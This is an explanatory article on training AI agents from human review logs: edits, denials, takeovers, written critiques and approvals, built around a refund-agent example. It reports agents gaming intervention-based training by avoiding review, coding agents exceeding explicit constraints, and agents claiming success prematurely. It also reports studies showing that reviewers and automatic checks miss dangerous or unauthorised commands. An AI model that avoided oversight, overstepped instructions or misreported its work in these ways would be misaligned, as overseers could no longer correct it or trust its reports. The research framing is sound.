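A log can come to contain the pair $y$ and $y'$ in two ways. Either the agent proposed $y$ and the reviewer changed it to $y'$, or the agent proposed $y'$ and the reviewer changed it to $y$. The edited version is the preferred one, so the probability that $y'$ wins is the first route's share of the total:

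$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the first term and applying the balance equation gives

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\pi_*(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_*(y' \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}}.$$

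Because the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$, the reference probabilities cancel, and the fraction in the denominator becomes $e^{-(c(x,y) - c(x,y'))/\beta}$. So

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $-c/\beta$.

Under the balance equation, reviewers who change high-cost proposals to low-cost ones must also make some edits in the other direction. Suppose the 500-dollar refund has a cost 0.2 higher than the 50-dollar refund, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best policy then makes the 50-dollar refund $(0.10/0.30) \times e^{2}$, or about 2.5, times as likely as the 500-dollar one. If reviewers change 74% of the 500-dollar proposals to 50 dollars, they must also change 30% of the 50-dollar proposals to 500 dollars. The 50-dollar refund is then the preferred action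 in $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of these logged pairs.

The last line printed by Misra and colleagues leaves out the factor $1/\beta$. Without it, the same pair would favour 50 dollars only 55% of the time. The factor also affects how a developer should set the coefficient in the DPO loss, written here as $\beta_D$ to distinguish it from the $\beta$ in the balance equation. With unlimited data, DPO on these pairs leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-c/(\beta\beta_D)}$, which equals the best policy only if $\beta_D$ is 1. Setting both to 0.1 would multiply the relative odds of the 50-dollar refund by $e^{20}$, about 485 million, instead of $e^{2}$, about 7. Real training stops long before that point, but it still pushes towards a policy far more extreme than the best one.

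### Reviewers who break the condition

A reviewer who ignores the draft and writes a fresh response drawn from the best policy satisfies the balance equation exactly. In that case $q(y' \mid x, y)$ equals $\pi_*(y' \mid x)$, but hardly anyone reviews this way.

The equation can hold even if reviewers make only small fixes, because it restricts the rates of an edit and its reversal, not their size. But some pairs may never appear in the log. If reviewers adjust cash amounts and store credits but never change one into the other, no chain of edits links the two groups, and you can't tell from the log which is better, however much data you collect. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for DPO doesn't cover this case, because it also requires reviewers to have some chance of turning any proposal into the best response.

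Reviewers in a hurry skip the laborious edits first, which biases the preference data. If they skipped all edits equally, both rates in the equation would fall by the same proportion and the preferences would not change. Suppose a short message and a long one are equally good, and the agent writes them equally often. Without time pressure, reviewers should shorten and lengthen at the same rate. If haste prevents 20% of the cuts but 80% of the additions, the short message is preferred in 80% of the pairs. DPO would then assign it about 1.4 more points of reward, only because deleting is quicker than writing.

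In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked one group of people to write feedback on a model's responses and a group of paid editors to revise the responses accordingly. Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. Across 3,274 responses, these edits removed 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the feedback added 33. The researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. They suggest this is probably because editors who admit to a major problem then have to fix it.

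The equation fails for corrections that nobody would reverse. No competent reviewer would change a correct 50-dollar refund to 500, so the reverse rate is zero and the ratio is infinite. The best policy would have to give the 500-dollar refund a probability of zero, which it cannot do while the cost is finite. The edits that fix the most obvious errors therefore fit Bradley-Terry worst. The direction of the preference is still right, but its strength is meaningless, and the DPO loss keeps falling as long as training raises the probability of the corrected output relative to the original.

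Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, used a different loss for this reason. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The loss rises again if training pushes the gap past 5, which keeps it from growing without limit. However, the target is the same regardless of how serious each error was.

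### Anchoring on the draft

A reviewer who starts from a draft tends to stay near it. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) measured this at Amazon using 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations that people had corrected. The drafts came from an older translation system. The corrected text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to a newer model's output in 23.7%. This is strong evidence of anchoring, but nobody translated the same sentences from scratch for comparison, so part of the difference could exist because the old system happened to write more like a human translator.

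Anchoring does more harm when the model improves. In the study by Dhaipule and colleagues, the corrected texts were worse than the new model's own translations in most respects, and better in only a few, such as following the company's style guide. Training the new model on them barely changed the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks, which rose by 1.8 percentage points with SFT and fell by 0.4 with DPO. The researchers then wrote a loss that treats the corrected text as less bad than the old draft, but not as something to copy. It tends to lower the probability of both, lowers the draft's more, and penalises any fall in the probability of the new model's original answer. It also limits how far the model can move at each token. With this loss, the pass rate rose by 14.9 points, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points. If a company replaces its agent every few months, last year's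 edits may still show what to avoid but be poor examples of what to write.

Anchored text isn't always worse. *Post-editese* (2019) describes two earlier studies that asked readers to choose between corrected machine translations and fresh human ones. In one, readers preferred the fresh translation by 63% to 37%. In the other, 49% preferred a corrected version and 42% the fresh one. Evidence from grammar correction hints that people would often like editors to change more. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four annotators judged 100 pairs of corrections. When a pair compared a rewrite with a more limited correction and the annotators reached a consensus, they preferred the rewrite 83.3% of the time, though only a handful of pairs met those conditions.

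For refunds, the risk that a reviewer will keep the agent's first idea depends on the field. The amount has a right answer, and a reviewer who knows it will probably enter it whatever the draft contained. The choice between a refund, a replacement and store credit is more open, so the reviewer is likely to leave the agent's choice in place.

### Who judges, and why

Users edit because they need the result, as Misra and colleagues point out, while companies usually have to pay people to compare outputs. Someone about to send an email has a reason to get it right, but also a reason to stop editing once it is good enough. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who wanted to keep editing AI drafts rather than write alone tended to give more weight to efficiency and reliability.

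A paid annotator has no stake in the result and may not know what the user wanted. *AttuneBench* (2026) includes a trial in which three annotators tried to predict which of two responses the original participant in a conversation had preferred. Their accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 72%. The trial covered only seven conversations, so the exact figures mean little. The refund reviewers fall between these two groups, since they are paid staff but are also responsible for what the shop pays out.

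Comparing and editing tend to produce different errors. A person comparing two outputs may choose the longer or politer one without checking details such as amounts, and has to pick one even when both are wrong. An editor has to work with the content of one output, but may fix an obvious mistake and leave an underlying one.

### Evidence from training

Translators were correcting machine output long before language models became agents, but companies typically kept only the corrected text and discarded the draft. Berger and colleagues tested what the draft adds as training data. They fine-tuned Tower Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 corrected German translations of Wikipedia text and 9,290 corrected Russian translations from Microsoft Office. The table gives an automatic quality score out of 100 and the share of test pairs in which the trained model assigned a higher probability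 to the corrected text than to the draft.

| Training | German quality | Russian quality | German pairs ranked correctly | Russian pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| SFT on corrected texts | 97.01 | 93.55 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO on pairs | 97.18 | 72.90 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| SFT, then SFT and IPO combined | 97.57 | 94.76 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

SFT made both the corrected texts and the faulty drafts more likely, because they share most of their words. Adding the preference pairs separated their likelihoods. IPO alone did badly in Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and ranking two translations does not teach a model the task.

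Berger and colleagues call edits reliable preferences "by construction", because the editor is trying to improve the text. Their experiment cannot confirm that edits are more reliable than comparisons, because it includes no independent comparisons. They rely instead on a 2018 study in which people agreed less when ranking pairs of translations than when rating them on a five-point scale. Editors can also make a text worse while trying to improve it, as the HelpSteer3 editors show.

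*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. It compares several datasets built on the same 32,000 prompts to train a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one, GPT-4 Turbo revised the small model's answer while changing as little as possible. In another, GPT-4 Turbo judged which of two independent answers from the small model was better. The revised pairs produced the strongest model. Combined with a new training objective, they improved Llama's score on a benchmark of difficult questions by 7.65%.

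That could simply mean that GPT-4 Turbo writes better than the small model, so the researchers also paired the small model's answers with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. Training on these pairs produced a worse model than training on the revisions, which suggests that the close match between an answer and its revision was itself useful. Human reviewers' edits would have the same advantage, but the reviewers may not be much better writers than the model they correct, as GPT-4 Turbo was, and they may have reasons to cut the work short.

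A pair can be too closely matched to be useful, though. *AIR* (2025) scored the outputs in preference pairs and found that training worked best on pairs whose scores differed by two or three points. Pairs only one point apart added noise, and edits as small as moving a comma probably would too.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including corrections and comparisons, in ten simulated tasks such as walking and driving. Several kinds gave competitive results, and the best kind varied by task. However, the corrections came from expert policies, and the researchers kept only those that scored higher than the original, a filter that a review log doesn't have.

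### Comparisons during live work

Staff can provide pairwise preferences during their normal work. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected them from 40 of Airbnb's customer support staff while they answered real customers. For each of more than 5,000 cases, the system showed two suggested replies in random order. The staff member marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they would use it, and explained why. The scale had three degrees of preference in each direction, so one judgement could carry up to 2.6 bits of information. Each person labelled about 11 cases a day and handled about as many customers as colleagues who labelled none.

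Human experts and a language model then checked whether the labels matched what the staff had sent. For preferences, the agreement score was 0.832, compared with 0.635 for labels that Airbnb had collected offline in spreadsheets. This score measures consistency, not whether the reply was right. Timing does not seem to explain the improvement, because in a separate test on about 2,000 cases, preferences labelled after the conversation were about as consistent as those labelled during it. Knowing the case and having a better tool are more plausible reasons.

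Training on the live labels also produced a better model. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, compared with 0.691 for offline labels, and its response correctness score rose from 0.851 to 0.882, compared with 0.868.

A pairwise preference shows which of two replies is better, but not whether the better one is fit to send. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the replies that staff had also chosen to use, citation accuracy rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718. A reviewer's edit to a refund always shows what was fit to use, because the shop pays the edited amount.

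### Choosing between them and checking the edits

Edits are the better choice when the agent makes specific mistakes that reviewers know how to fix, particularly if it rarely proposes the right action. Comparisons usually cost extra, but they are better when people can recognise a good response more easily than they can write one, or when the options differ in approach. They also suit an agent that already does well. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations taught the most at the start, when the learner knew little about the reward, and that comparisons were more useful later, for fine adjustments. Very good and very bad drafts are both poor material for editing. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 project excluded responses that most annotators found perfect, since nothing needed fixing, and those they found useless, since an editor would have to start again.

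A shop can use a few comparisons to check the quality of its logged edits. If it made 120 edits last month, a second reviewer would make two choices for each one, without knowing where either option came from: the edited version against the original, and the edited version against a fresh proposal that the agent wrote without seeing the edit. Some of the fresh proposals should come from a different model or a person, to test for anchoring on the agent's whole approach. At one minute each, the 240 choices take four hours, and the 120 choices in each comparison are enough to estimate a win rate to within about nine percentage points.

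If the edited versions often lose to the originals, the edits are unreliable and the shop should find out why before training on them. If the edited versions beat the originals but lose to the fresh proposals, reviewers are improving drafts without reaching a good response. Those edits can still show the agent what to avoid, but the edited versions would make bad SFT targets.

The same choices can correct the strength of the preferences. Suppose a reward model trained on the edits predicts that certain responses will win 88% of the time, a reward difference of two points, but the second reviewer picks them only 73% of the time, a difference of one point. The edits exaggerate the difference, as corrections tend to when nobody reverses them. Jeon and colleagues' framework gives each kind of feedback its own $\rho$, so the shop can set $\rho$ to 2 for edits and 1 for comparisons. This halves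 the reward differences the model infers from the edits and lets it learn from both kinds of feedback.

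## Training on denials, takeovers and stated reasons

If a product has only "allow" and "deny" buttons, its log records that the reviewer denied the 500-dollar lamp refund, but not why. The reviewer may have wanted to pay 50 dollars, send a new lamp or ask for a photo first. Or the agent may have opened the wrong customer's order four steps earlier, in which case no amount would have been right.

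Training on that entry alone makes the right refund only slightly more likely. If training eliminates the 500-dollar proposal and its probability of 0.30 spreads over the other outputs in proportion to their existing probabilities, the probability of the 50-dollar refund rises from 0.10 to about 0.14.

### Learning from separate good and bad labels

DPO needs a pair of outputs, and a denial supplies only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss for outputs that each have a single label, good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. With $s(y)$ defined as for DPO, the losses for a good and a bad output are

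$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta(s(y) - z_0)\big)\Big), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - s(y))\big)\Big).$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. If training makes a good output more likely only through a crude change to the whole policy, $z_0$ rises too and the loss hardly improves. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count.

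With $\lambda_U$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.1 and $z_0$ held at zero, the loss for the denied 500-dollar refund starts at 0.5. If training lowers the refund's probability from 0.30 to 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.46. The loss is the same whether the lost probability goes to the 50-dollar refund or to a 400-dollar one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, and KTO still matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Switching from DPO to KTO raised one model's score on maths word problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. The score was 50.0% when KTO used only one output from each pair. For another model, KTO did better than DPO with all the data, even after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples from KTO's training data.

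When there are more good examples than bad ones, or the reverse, the two kinds need different weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If the shop's reviewers approved 380 proposals and denied 120, and $\lambda_D$ is 1, then $\lambda_U$ should be between 2.1 and 3.2. They suggest giving bad examples even more weight when avoiding harm matters most, which may apply to refunds that cannot be recovered.

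KTO learns little from examples that the policy already ranks far above or below the reference point. This limits the harm from mistaken denials, but it also makes an agent's entrenched bad habits harder to correct. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a successor, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which trains the policy as if it were a classifier of good and bad outputs, with the implied reward as its score. If a reviewer denies a proposal whose score is four points above the reference point, KTO pushes against it only 7% as strongly as it would at the reference point, while BCO pushes almost twice as strongly as it would there.

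Another variant, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, fixes $z_0$ at zero, which saves computation. It clearly beat KTO on some datasets and clearly lost to it on others, so a developer would have to test both. Neither method can supply the action that the reviewer wanted.

### Takeovers in situations the agent reaches

A reviewer who takes over from the agent does supply that action, and often several in a row. In the lamp example, the reviewer might close the wrong order, open the right one, pay 50 dollars and hand the conversation back. These records are better than ordinary demonstrations at showing how to recover from a mistake, because the skilled staff who give demonstrations rarely open the wrong order.

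An agent that only imitates demonstrations can go badly wrong after one mistake, because the mistake can put it in a situation it has never seen. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong. It then averages about 2 errors in a 20-step task and about 7 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors.

DAgger, the method introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), addresses this problem. The agent acts, and an expert labels the right action in every situation the agent reached. The developer adds these labels to the training data, retrains the agent and repeats. If the agent then errs 1% of the time in the situations it reaches, it makes on average 0.2 errors in 20 steps and 0.4 in 40. In general, error under DAgger grows linearly rather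 than quadratically with the length of the task, provided the expert is close to optimal. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also proves guarantees for a version of DAgger with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses.

Labelling every step is tedious, and impractical when a robot or a car is moving. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the human watches and takes control only when something goes wrong, and training uses the human's actions. A reviewer's edit is like a takeover that lasts one step. *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains that a related method, ThriftyDAgger, times interventions by how new or risky a situation is. This resembles a filter that flags actions for review.

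Retraining changes which situations the agent reaches, so the shop cannot get DAgger's full benefit from last month's log alone and would have to keep collecting takeovers. The quality of those takeovers matters too. In one robot experiment in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as the human operator made more poor interventions. A method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning reached a stable 100% after 60 minutes.

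Even good takeovers can teach the wrong skill. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, note that an agent trained only on the expert's actions may learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them. For example, if the agent promises a customer 500 dollars and the reviewer takes over to apologise and withdraw the promise, imitating the reviewer teaches the agent to apologise for such promises and withdraw them rather than avoid making them.

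### The intervention as a penalty

The decision to step in is itself evidence that something went wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) bases a training method on this idea, because people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid situations that require such braking, rather than treat the braking as an example of good driving.

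RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to reduce interventions. The expert can still take over for a few steps, and the algorithm uses the resulting data without treating the expert's actions as targets.

This can help with mistakes made several steps before a denial. Suppose the agent opens the wrong order at step 3 and the reviewer denies the refund at step 6. If a denial always follows and the algorithm discounts future rewards by 10% per step, opening the wrong order has a value of $-0.9^3$, or about −0.73. Opening the right order has a value near zero if reviewers approve what follows. With enough cases of both kinds, the algorithm can find the early mistake even though no reviewer mentioned it. A shop with 120 denials a month may take a long time to collect enough cases.

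The method depends on when people intervene. In the researchers' main model, the expert compares the action they would take in situation $x$ with the agent's action:

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid x) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } Q(x, a_{\text{expert}}) > Q(x, a_{\text{agent}}) + \delta,\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $Q(x,a)$ is the expert's estimate of the total future reward after action $a$, and $\delta$ is how much worse the agent's action can be before the expert objects. The probability $p$ is slightly below 1, such as 0.95, so the expert sometimes misses a bad action or interrupts a good one. The expert may be good at judging actions but bad at performing them.

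Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with experts at three skill levels for each task. The table gives average scores, where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy. In the "random timing" column, interventions were unrelated to the agent's mistakes.

| Task | RLIF | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 40.9 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 30.3 |
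| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 | 42.9 |

RLIF's advantage was largest with weak experts. On the walking task, an expert who scored about 20 trained an RLIF agent that scored 102.9, while HG-DAgger reached 11.9. When the same expert intervened at random, RLIF scored only 19.1. With the strongest walking expert, an HG-DAgger variant with random interventions slightly beat RLIF, 112.7 to 109.0, so imitation remains a good choice when the expert is excellent.

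In two tests on a real robot, with a human operator watching for mistakes, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. But denials from a reviewer who clears a queue at the end of a shift may be more like the interventions in the random-timing column.

### Many ways to avoid a denial

Even well-timed interventions can fail to define the task. Pronovost and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land, and an expert intervened only when it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF agent avoided interventions by staying away from the ground. Similarly, if reviewers deny only refunds that are too large, an agent can avoid denials by refunding nothing. Training an agent to minimise interventions can also reward it for avoiding review.

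Pronovost and colleagues describe this problem geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The policies that trigger the fewest interventions form one face of the space of these points. If the expert intervenes on every action that differs from the best one, the face shrinks to a single point, the best policy. But if the expert objects to just one bad action, the face is large and contains many useless policies. In the limit, RLIF selects among them as if the task had no reward, favouring more random behaviour.

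Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also takes into account the policy that the agent started with, $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(x_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\omega$ sets the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. Among policies that avoid interventions, RIFT therefore favours those that behave like the original agent. In the test it landed the spacecraft, and it also handled interventions that came several steps late, while RLIF got worse.

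The formula is the usual reinforcement learning objective for language models, with denials as the only reward, so developers who use that objective already have this safeguard. The safeguard works only if the starting agent knows something useful about the task. Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT only with simulated experts. When they started from a policy that was trained on interventions alone and succeeded almost half the time, RIFT brought no real improvement.

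Another remedy is to add a reward for completing the task. In a robot simulation in *GAINS* (2026), RLIF with interventions as its only feedback performed about as well for the first 3,000 or so steps as a version that also received success rewards and safety penalties. The intervention-only version then deteriorated rapidly because it was mainly learning to avoid interventions. The shop could use the outcome field in its log to reward cases that close without a further complaint.

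### Training on the reason for a correction

Reviewers can resolve much of a denial's ambiguity by writing one sentence. "Only the lamp was broken" points to an error in the amount, and "wrong customer" points to an error in an earlier step. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such explanations adds anything to training on the corrected action.

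Their agents worked on two benchmarks. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses tools to change bookings, cancel orders or process returns, much like the refund agent. In WebShop, it searches an online store and buys the item that fits a request. Each of four student models attempted every training task 16 times, and an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then judged every step. For each mistake, the expert wrote a critique, typically one sentence long, and gave the action the student should have taken.

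Earlier methods, including the one in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), trained language models on expert actions in situations that matter to the learner. Zeng and colleagues kept the student's mistake in the context and added a fixed message marking the step as wrong. They trained the student to write the critique and then the corrected action. In later use, the agent acts without these critiques or messages.

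The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each student completed. "Action only" removes the mistake from the context and trains on the corrected action. The last three columns keep the mistake and train on both the critique and the corrected action, on the critique alone, or on the corrected action alone.

| Benchmark and student | Untrained | Action only | Mistake kept: both | Mistake kept: critique | Mistake kept: action |
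|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
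| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 |

Training on both the critique and the corrected action beat training on the corrected action alone in all eight settings, by 8.4 percentage points on average. The gain was 27.3 points in one setting, Nemotron on WebShop, and averaged 5.6 points in the other seven. Training on the critique alone also beat training on the corrected action alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average. The tests used only 60 τ²-Bench tasks and 100 WebShop requests, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the overall result is convincing because it was consistent across settings.

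On τ²-Bench, the expert had access to the reference solution, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden instructions, which the students lacked. When the researchers withheld this information from the expert, the three smaller students' success rates fell by an average of 7.5 points. Gemma 4 E2B dropped from 46.6% to 34.2%, slightly below the 35.9% it had reached with corrected actions from the fully informed expert. All three students still did better than before training. A refund reviewer falls between the informed and uninformed expert, because they may be able to check warehouse records that the agent cannot open but have no answer key.

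Several further results bear on how to use a log of reasons:

- **Correct steps need some weight.** The researchers also trained on the steps that the expert approved, at one tenth of the weight of a correction. Leaving these steps out cost Nemotron 7.1 points on τ²-Bench, and raising their weight to one half cost it 5.6.
- **The agent's own mistakes can teach more than an expert's successes.** On WebShop, training on the expert's complete solutions cut success to between 15% and 19%, below the untrained students. These agents kept searching and never bought anything. On τ²-Bench, however, the two smaller Gemma students did best with an equal mix of expert solutions and critiques.
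- **A second round does not always help.** New critiques of the retrained agents added 5.3 points on average on WebShop. On τ²-Bench, two students improved and two got worse.

Zeng and colleagues also let the expert correct the agents during the test. On WebShop, the trained agents needed about 3 corrections per task, compared with more than 5 for the untrained ones. But with these corrections, the trained agents completed only about 72% of tasks, compared with 80% for the untrained agents. The researchers suggest that the errors the expert missed had become more damaging. So a shop that saw denials fall after training could not conclude from this alone that its refunds had improved.

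### What people refuse, and why

Public software projects offer a large record of real refusals. A coding agent submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it or close it. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from human developers. They found no explanation in 69.0% of the agents' rejections and 62.4% of the humans', a small difference.

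When a rejection was explained, the reason was seldom faulty code. Bugs or broken compatibility accounted for only 1.1% of the agents' rejections, or 6 of 545. In 9.2%, the project had chosen another solution, and in 7.5%, the request or the project had become inactive. Devin closes its own requests after inactivity, which explains about a third of its rejections. Another 2.9% were experiments that nobody had meant to merge. Together, these three reasons make up 63% of the explained agent rejections, and none of them shows that the code was bad. An earlier study by Watanabe and colleagues, which Nakashima and colleagues cite, likewise traced most of 92 rejections of Claude Code's work to the project's circumstances, such as an alternative solution or a request that was too large.

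In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes that agents had proposed to make software faster, and ran some of the rejected code. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections. The acceptance rate rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent requests that the project had merged before. The researchers found no comparable link between acceptance and the type of fix, its tests or its measurements.

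Of 23 rejected changes that the researchers managed to run, 6 produced the claimed speed-up. If "rejected" meant "did not make the software faster", about a quarter of these labels would be wrong. The pilot was small and mostly used test workloads built by agents, and maintainers may have had good reasons unrelated to speed for rejecting the changes. However, Qi and colleagues cite work by Wang and Yang in which two quality problems, incomplete code and weak testing, were more common reasons for rejecting AI-generated requests.

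In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Human experts checked a sample of these episodes and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine objections.

The most common problem, in 38.3% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit constraint. One developer asked for a small database change, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 27.0% of episodes the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 22.6% it misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Faulty code appeared in 17.8%. An episode could have more than one problem.

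Cases where an agent broke a constraint make good training data because the rule is already in the agent's context. Misread requests are harder to use because in 44.1% of them the developer had left out something important. For example, one developer who wanted numbered pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. Penalising the scrolling page teaches the agent that it is a bad design, but it might be better to teach the agent to ask which kind of pagination the developer means.

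The cause was impossible to determine in 26.9% of all episodes and in almost half of those with faulty code, even though every episode included a written objection. The cause labels are also uncertain, since the language model's labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time. Developers who silently rejected or fixed the agent's work do not appear in the data, so it overrepresents the kinds of mistakes that people complain about.

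### When the denied action was right

A reviewer at the shop might deny a 50-dollar refund because a colleague has just paid it. Software might also record a denial because no reviewer answered within an hour. In both cases the refund was right given what was in the agent's context. Training on either denial makes the agent less willing to propose the same refund for the next customer with a broken lamp.

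A minority of such denials can be enough to reverse what KTO learns. Suppose reviewers deny a share $q$ of correct lamp refunds for reasons outside the agent's context and approve the rest. With $z_0$ fixed and $u = \sigma(\beta(s(y) - z_0))$, the average loss for these refunds is

$$(1-q)\,\lambda_D\,(1-u) + q\,\lambda_U\,u.$$

Training makes the refund more likely only if $(1-q)\lambda_D$ is greater than $q\lambda_U$. With equal weights, training makes the refund less likely only if reviewers deny it more than half the time. But the shop's 380 approvals and 120 denials give a $\lambda_U$ of about 3, which lowers that threshold to 25%. If reviewers deny 30% of correct lamp refunds because someone has already paid, training makes these refunds less likely even though reviewers approve the other 70%.

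Changing the weights would not solve this, because the agent needs to tell the two situations apart. If the shop adds recent payments to the agent's context, the agent can learn from the same denials to check for a payment before it proposes another. Until then, the shop should leave out denials caused by duplicates and timeouts. A short menu of reasons, such as "wrong amount", "wrong order", "already paid" and "need more information", would let the shop separate these cases without asking reviewers to write much.

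Written reasons need a similar check. In the WebShop experiment, Zeng and colleagues let the expert use hidden information to find mistakes, but told it to explain them using only facts the student could see. A reviewer who knows from the warehouse that only the lamp broke could follow the same rule and write "the customer's photo shows damage to the lamp only". If there is no such photo, the useful correction is for the agent to ask the customer for one.

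## What approvals and silence tell the learner

Approvals are usually the most common decision in a review log and the easiest to turn into training data. SFT can use each approved proposal as a target, and KTO can use it as a good example. Both uses depend on the reviewer having checked a refund before approving it. If reviewers approve without checking, the log labels wrong refunds as good ones, and those entries look just like the rest.

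### How often reviewers catch a bad action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how well people review the commands of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the test, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

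Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A perfect reviewer at the shop would approve 98% of refunds. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands. They are also easier to judge, because a plan describes the work in words, while a permission prompt interrupts the work to show one command.

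The experiment probably understates how carefully people review when they have something to lose, because the testers were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it called replacing manual approval "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

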